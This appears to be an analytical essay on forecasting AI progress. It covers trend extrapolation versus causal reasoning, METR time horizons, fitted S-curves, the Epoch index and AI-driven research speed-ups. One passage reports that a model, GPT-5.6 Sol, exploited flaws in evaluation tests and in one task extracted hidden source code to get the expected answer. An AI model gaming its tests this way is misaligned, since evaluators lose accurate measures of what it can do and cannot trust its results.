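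Yudkowsky objected to extending a trend past a change in whatever produces it. In 2008 he would not have bet against someone who extended Moore's law to 2015, because human engineers would still be designing the chips, but he would have bet against extending it past the arrival of machines that think a million times faster than those engineers. He asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of speed-ups failed to continue. Hanson put the chance at between a quarter and a half, even though the forecast gives the next doubling time to within a few weeks.

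Hanson replied the next day in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*. He argued that people think about anything by ignoring some of its details and keeping others, and that which details they should keep depends on their purpose. A hammer and a mask may have similar texture and colour, which matters to someone choosing a wall decoration but doesn't help anyone work out how hard the hammer will be to carry around. So no likeness is superficial in itself. Hanson claimed that research on innovation and economic growth had already identified the details that matter for AI, and that AI resembles farming and industry in those details.

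Yudkowsky answered in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that somebody has to decide which things belong together, and that the forecast depends mostly on this decision. He argued that calling human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI all "singularities" nearly assumes the conclusion. He contrasted two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. One person has seen other people drink hemlock and die. Another has never seen anyone drink it, but knows what its poison does to the junctions between nerves and muscles. Only the second person could make a prediction about a creature that nobody had ever poisoned. Yudkowsky also noted that nobody in Hanson's examples learns anything new about a hammer by comparing it with other objects.

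Hanson gave his best answer in the comments. He described Yudkowsky's scenario as a largely self-contained system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge, and whose growth speeds up because a feedback gets stronger. Economists had spent decades testing ideas about such systems. This is a much better argument than a list of past speed-ups, because Hanson identifies a cause that AI and earlier economies might share. He also concedes part of Yudkowsky's point, since his argument no longer depends on the likeness between the growth curves.

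### When the cause of a trend changes

Yudkowsky later supported his side with an argument from economics, the Lucas critique. Economists had found that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relation known as the Phillips curve. The data came from years when the Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When it began to tolerate more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices and changed their behaviour, and the relation shifted. In 1976 Robert Lucas concluded that predicting the effect of a new policy requires modelling what people want and what constrains them, because a pattern in past data may depend on the old policy.

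Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's law. He asked Kurzweil why his chart continued the same trend past the date when $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect, since engineers produce Moore's law and faster engineers should speed it up.

A naive calculation shows how much faster progress could become. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then start running on those computers themselves. The next doubling takes 18 months and each later one takes half as long as the last, so the whole series takes 36 months. Yudkowsky believes that progress would speed up, though he does not believe the 36-month figure.

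Chips might also get harder to improve. Intel has had to spend exponentially more on research and factories to keep chips improving at the same pace. Yudkowsky replies that it would be a strange coincidence if the difficulty jumped just as AI took over the research. That is a fair answer to someone who predicts no speed-up, but it does not show how large the speed-up would be. The AI researchers would also still have to wait for people to build factories.

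The Lucas critique implies that a trend may speed up or slow down when its cause changes, so it doesn't favour fast growth in general. Pig iron output grew rapidly after 1950 because of postwar building, and that growth did not outlast the building. AI's growth could slow in the same way if investors stopped paying for larger data centres.

### What philosophers ask of an analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument from analogy. Two things are alike in certain known ways and one has a further feature, so the other probably has it too. Good and bad arguments share this form, and nobody has found a general rule that separates them, though philosophers have studied such arguments for centuries.

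Counting the similarities between two curves does not show whether one can help forecast the other. For example, "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so. A closer match can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars resembles those lakes more today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, but it was more likely to support life then because it was warmer. Similarly, a curve that fits AI's history more closely is not always a better guide to its future.

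In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished the likenesses between two things from the connections within each. For iron and AI, the likeness is the shape of the curves. One connection within iron's history is between railway building and the demand for rails. Hesse required the connections to be causal, and she rejected an analogy if the second thing was known to lack something essential to those connections. She also required likenesses that people can observe without a theory. A shared equation was not enough. The same equation describes the vibration of an elliptical drumskin and the balance of an acrobat, but no feature of one corresponds to a feature of the other.

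Hesse's rules exclude too much. Physicists learned a great deal about electricity from its mathematical likeness to gravity. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour and its crooked path, and suggested that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause that linked the twelve properties to this one, and he did not treat the list as proof. He wrote, "Let the experiment be made," and his prediction turned out to be right.

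Paul Bartha proposed two looser conditions. First, the familiar case must have a clear connection between the known similarities and the predicted feature. This connection can be a cause, a mathematical proof or a strong statistical correlation. Second, there must be no known difference that would break the connection in the new case.

The forecast that India's steel stock will eventually level off has good support. In rich countries, the stock per person levelled off once people had most of the buildings and machines they needed, and Indians need similar things. The comparison between cumulative iron production and AI does not support a forecast, because iron's slow start did not cause its later growth.

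John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any general conditions distinguish good analogies from bad ones. He thinks each good analogy depends on a particular fact true of both things, and that we can judge the analogy only by investigating that fact. For example, physicists in the early 19th century likened heat to a fluid because it flows from hot places to cold ones, and wrongly inferred that it could not be created or destroyed. Their reasoning seemed sound until experiments showed that heat and work can be converted into each other.

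Engineers treat analogies in Norton's way. The Reynolds analogy is the idea that a fluid flowing through a pipe loses heat to the walls by the same process that slows it down. If so, a simple equation links friction, which is easy to measure, to heat loss, which is not:

f/8 = St

Here f measures friction and St measures the rate of heat transfer. Engineers tested the equation instead of debating how alike the two processes were. It works roughly for gases in turbulent flow and fails for liquids. Similarly, physicists who compared the atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid predicted well which nuclei would split, but predicted the energy levels of nuclei badly. Confirming one forecast from an analogy therefore does not confirm the others.

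Bartha (2020) agrees with Norton that there is no universal scheme for analogical inference. But Norton's approach gives little guidance when nobody knows what fact the two things share, as with AI and iron. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* distinguishes conceptual analogies from predictive ones. An analogy can help explain an idea even if it fails as a prediction, so forecasters can still use iron to show what a long slow start looks like.

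### In defence of simple extrapolation

People who reason from causes do not have an obviously better forecasting record than people who reason from similar cases. Psychologists have found that people predict the date they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year. The more detail they imagine about where and how they will shop, the more optimistic and less accurate their predictions become. People who run a project also tend to predict its completion date less accurately than experienced outsiders who know only how similar projects went.

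In the hindcasts of technology costs, too, simple formulas did better than a more elaborate one.

Hanson added that anyone can invent a theory about the distant future, and that people should trust only ideas that have already worked on familiar problems. Yudkowsky admitted that he could hardly think of a historical case where causal reasoning had competed with extending a trend. A commenter on *The Weak Inside View* asked how anyone could tell whether the causal evidence was one-sided enough to override a trend, and which side it favoured.

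In 1970, an engineer who examined the causes would have forecast coal power better than someone who extended the trend, but for solar power, extending the trend would have worked far better than the IEA's method of reasoning from policies. Coal costs fell because of gains in efficiency, which engineers had measured for decades. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI, because researchers do not know why larger models keep improving. A causal forecast of AI would therefore rest on something closer to the IEA's assumptions than to the measured efficiency of a boiler.

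Yudkowsky replies that last year's shopping is a good guide only because this year's is so similar. He also objects that people who use different reference classes cannot resolve their disagreement, whereas people with different causal models can look for an observation on which the models differ. He is right that arguments over reference classes usually go unresolved, but people can test a reference class with hindcasts, as the cost researchers did.

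A forecaster can combine methods. In the probability example, the starting chances came from past trends, and evidence about AI itself then changed them. The better the causal evidence, the further a forecaster should move from the starting chances, and evidence as good as the coal engineer's justifies a large move.

An analogy between AI and an earlier technology supports a forecast to the extent that it meets these conditions:

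1. Both curves measure the same sort of thing, such as performance or annual output, and neither is a running total that cannot fall.
2. The set of past cases includes technologies that stalled or failed.
3. The forecast stays roughly the same with other reasonable measures, start dates and reference classes.
4. Something besides the shape of the curve shows which stage of the earlier history AI has reached.
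5. A known cause, or at least a strong correlation across many cases, connects the features that AI shares with the earlier technology to what happened next.
6. That connection also holds for AI, and nothing that would break it is likely to change during the period of the forecast.
7. The evidence is more probable on this forecast than on its rivals.

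## AI's own record compared with the historical curves

AI now has a measured record of its own, so forecasters no longer have to start from iron. The best-known series comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR estimates each system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon measures performance, so it is closer to the fuel an ironworks burned per tonne of iron than to the tonnage it produced.

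### How METR measures a time horizon

METR paid skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and recorded how long they took. AI systems then attempted the same tasks several times each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, which is to fit a logistic curve to each system's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

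Here p is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time t, h is its 50 per cent time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 0.6, the system succeeds on 20 per cent of 20-hour tasks, half of 2-hour tasks and 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks, so its 80 per cent horizon is 12 minutes.

The next table lists some of the best systems of their time. The last column follows from the dates and horizons.

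| Released | System | 50% time horizon | Months per doubling since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 7 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 110 minutes | 5 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 4 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | 4 |

The last row is the least certain. METR added longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure of a work week, which the table counts as 40 hours, comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information. METR's tasks also changed between the earlier rows, so a difference of a month in the last column means little.

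Even so, the doubling time has clearly shortened. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, put it at about seven months since 2019 and noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's first update of 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same figure Faisal reports for November. So the trend seems to have steepened once, around 2024, and then held roughly steady.

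The forum post predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Companies had recently begun spending heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and they could increase that spending very quickly only while it was a small part of their budgets. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

### What the tasks leave out

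The tasks in METR's earlier suite were too short to measure the best systems well, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours on it unreliable. The tasks were also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer could check. The people METR timed knew nothing about the project beforehand, so an 8-hour horizon means roughly a day's work for a new hire in one of a few technical fields. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

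Some systems also cheat on the tests used to evaluate them. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, exploited flaws in tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question time horizons as a unit for measuring AI progress. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 systems, they estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared this with how long it took people. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty hardly changed across tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although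 both are tenfold gains.

The best systems passed through that easy stretch between GPT-4 and o3, so part of the apparent speed-up around 2024 may come from the choice of tasks. That choice can't explain the fast growth since then, when horizons were already above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

Progress on checkable tasks may also carry over poorly to work that needs judgement. In one test in METR's November update, models designed new evaluations for AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

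Naam makes a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He reports that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the length of real research tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart implies. This is a serious challenge to reading METR's horizons as a measure of ordinary work. However, if staff give harder tasks to better models, the success rate could stay flat while the models improve, which would make real tasks a poor measure of growth.

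### Why test scores look flat and then steep

Most AI tests give a score between 0 and 100 per cent, so even a steady rise in ability produces an S-curve in the scores.

Suppose every question on a test has difficulty D, and a model with ability A answers a share 1/(1 + e^−(A − D)) of them correctly. Ability starts at 0 and rises by 1 each year.

| Year | Ability | Score on a test with D = 5 | Score on a test with D = 8 |
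|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 2 | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 27% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 4.7% |
| 6 | 6 | 73% | 12% |
| 8 | 8 | 95% | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 99.3% | 88% |

On the easier test, the model gains about 1 point in the first year, 23 points in the sixth and 1 point in the tenth. Someone who followed only this test would see stagnation, then a breakthrough, then a plateau. On the harder test, the apparent breakthrough would come three years later. A real test mixes easy and hard questions, so its scores rise over more years but still change little at the start and end.

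Scores on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, have risen through nearly the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent. The best early score was under 2 per cent, according to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98 per cent on the hardest tier in September 2026. The two figures come from different sets of problems, so the rise is approximate.

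Researchers can undo the distortion by converting a score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which in the example gives A − D exactly. A score of 2 per cent becomes −3.9 and 98 per cent becomes +3.9. Near 0 or 100 per cent, though, a tiny change in the score greatly changes the log-odds. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with neutral software around the model, but 99.9 per cent with a proprietary adapter. The same model's log-odds therefore rose from 0.5 to 6.9, almost as much as the rise over the whole history of FrontierMath.

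### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines more than fifty tests into one index by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, much as in the example. The index has no maximum. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. Models without the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI introduced that month gained only 6 points a year. GPT-5 set a record of 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. Globaia gives a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

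The record rose at about 15 points a year from August 2025 to June 2026, then at about 27 from June to November. The second figure is based on only five months and two models. Epoch also recalculates all the scores whenever it adds models, which can change earlier scores by a few points. If the latest gain is overstated by 4 points, the second rate falls to about 18.

The index's linear rise is consistent with the exponential rise in METR's time horizon. If ability increases steadily, and each tenfold increase in a task's length makes it harder by the same amount, the horizon grows by the same factor every year. So whether AI is improving exponentially depends partly on the unit of measurement, and exponential growth in the horizon doesn't by itself show that research is speeding up.

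### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania challenged METR's exponential in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They took 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted

h = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

where d is a model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and the date of the midpoint. The best fit put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, eight months in the past. A logistic curve stands at half its ceiling at the midpoint, and the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of around two hours, so the fit implied a ceiling of roughly four hours.

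The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but these figures greatly overstate its advantage. The researchers measured errors in minutes, so the newest models, which have the longest horizons, dominate the result. A 10 per cent error on a two-hour horizon is 12 minutes, or 144 when squared, while a 100 per cent error on GPT-4's four-minute horizon adds only 16. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon so that equal percentage errors count equally. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and the researchers judged both curves on the data used to fit them. They admit that the comparison is unfair.

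They preferred their model of multiplied S-curves, with two components, the base model and its reasoning:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The model's fitted midpoints were November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Its curve stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levels off. Its error of 204 was worse than the simple S-curve's.

METR rejects logistic fits because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because small changes in early data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. The second reason is stronger, because the lack of a slowdown rules out only a ceiling near the present level.

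The simple S-curve failed almost immediately. Eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of about 12 hours, three times the ceiling the curve implied. METR had by then expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but that change is too small to explain the gap. Astral Codex Ten shows the next model far above the curve.

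The two-component model fit the data for longer because it had predicted fast growth until the summer. Its predicted plateau has not arrived either, if the reported horizon for GPT-6 Astra is even roughly right. The version of the paper accepted for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, nevertheless has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and its abstract still puts the midpoint in the past.

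These results refute the model's dates, but not its premise that AI's progress comes from a few components that each run out. The model's defenders can still say that a new breakthrough kept growth going. To make it testable, they would have to specify in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how often to expect one.

### Three curves through the same points

The failure of one S-curve doesn't show that growth is exponential, because other curves fit a short record equally well. Suppose a system's horizon is 2 hours at the start of a year and 4, 8 and 16 hours at four-month intervals after that. The table compares an exponential curve with two alternatives. In the first, the initial doubling takes 4.4 months and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The second is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 hours.

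| Month | Exponential | Shrinking doubling time | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| 12 | 16 | 16.3 | 16.0 |
| 24 | 128 | 358 | 87 |
| 36 | 1,024 | 148,000 | 174 |

All three curves stay within 7 per cent of the data in the first year, well inside the uncertainty of METR's estimates. Two years later, the forecasts are about a month of work, half a year of work, and more than 70 years of work. The curve in the middle column reaches infinity in month 44. More frequent measurements during the first year would hardly help a forecaster choose between the curves, because they differ so little there. The forecaster needs some other reason to prefer one.

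### The inputs behind AI's growth

The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Globaia. Cheaper chips cannot explain all of this growth. The cost of a transistor fell by 39 per cent a year in its best decades, so the same money bought about 1.6 times as many each year. Even if computing for AI became cheaper that quickly, companies would still have had to triple their spending every year.

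Spending on training runs cannot triple every year for long. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion now would cost $243 billion in five years. The cost of a chip factory rose far more slowly, doubling about every four years.

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold early in 2026. Todd attributes the acceleration to Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold.

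If one of two companies has 90 per cent of sales and grows 3.5-fold a year, and the other grows 10-fold, their total sales grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth speeds up. The total can never grow more than 10-fold a year, so extrapolating its acceleration would be a mistake.

Like iron producers, AI companies have needed customers who kept paying for more capacity. Iron output stalled after 1974, when rich countries wanted less new steel. Chips are a closer comparison because chip and AI companies also pay researchers to find new methods to replace exhausted ones. Unlike blast furnaces, however, AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors.

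### AI's help with AI research

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including test scores. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

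The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The company's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic had merely been catching up with its rivals, or that their earlier models had been better tuned to the tests.

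METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. Research could still be going only twice as fast, because if AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take half as long. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

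Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends this in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could help others go faster. He may be right, but the redactions mean that the most important estimate in the debate depends on METR's judgement alone and covers only one company.

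A second measurement comes from Anthropic. Globaia reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development that its model Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 12 per cent in May and 26 per cent in August. No part of the work was fully automated. Because this share cannot exceed 100 per cent, its steep rise is as hard to interpret as a rise in a test score. In log-odds, the share rose by 2.6 in the first two months and by 0.9 in the next three, so its growth slowed on that scale.

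### When the feedback sustains itself

AI can speed up research without causing progress to accelerate indefinitely. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability multiplies the available research effort by 2ᵃ, and the next doubling requires 2ᵇ times as much effort as the last because the easier discoveries have already been made. Each doubling then takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. In Ord's growth equation, r is 1 + a − b.

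Progress accelerates only if a is greater than b. Take a first doubling that lasts 12 months, and let b be 0.8:

| AI's contribution | a | Length of second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.9 months |
| Partial | 0.4 | 15.8 months |
| Does all the research | 1 | 10.4 months |

With a partial contribution, AI takes five months off the second doubling, but progress still slows down. Comparing research with and without AI would show a real speed-up in every year of the slowdown. The doublings keep getting shorter only in the last row, and if that continued, infinitely many would occur in less than eight years. The table holds *a* fixed and leaves out growth in spending and human staff, which could keep progress going even when the feedback is weak.

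METR's estimate of twofold progress does not show which row applies. Globaia relays an argument by writers at Scheme that a one-time jump fits the data as well as a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. Evidence about b would help to decide between these two explanations. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next year, but Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

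Zvi thinks Anthropic's unreleased models weaken the case for a single jump. Someone who looked only at the public models could say that progress stepped up once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise didn't change pace. The newer unreleased models continue the faster trend, which shows that the higher rate lasted, but a rate that rose once and stayed there would produce the same pattern.

The two explanations give different forecasts for 2027. If the present pace holds, AI will make about two years of progress at the old rate that year, or around 30 points on Anthropic's index. A model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes feedback and gives four to five years of progress, or 60 to 75 points. All six of the group's forecasters now expect 2027 to bring an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding and match the research judgement of its best people. Three months earlier,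 even the most bullish of them put the chance that progress would already be this fast at less than 4 per cent. Such a large revision after one report is a good reason to treat the new date cautiously too.

### What history adds to direct measurements

Iron's growth curve adds nothing to these measurements as a guide to AI's speed, but the histories of other technologies can still help forecasters judge how wrong a measured trend might be. In the formula from the cost hindcasts, a forecast t years ahead based on n years of data has an error variance of K²(t + t²/n). The faster trend at Anthropic covers about one year, so a forecast three years ahead has a variance of about 12K². Three quarters of that comes from error in estimating the trend. With seven years of data, the variance would be about 4.3K², and error in the trend would account for only 30 per cent of it. AI may not behave like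 solar panels or transistors, but a forecaster who claims more accuracy than this for a one-year trend should explain why.

As with coal power, breaking AI's growth down by cause could reveal a coming slowdown that is not visible in the total. This would mean separately tracking larger training runs, better methods found by people, and research done by AI over several years.
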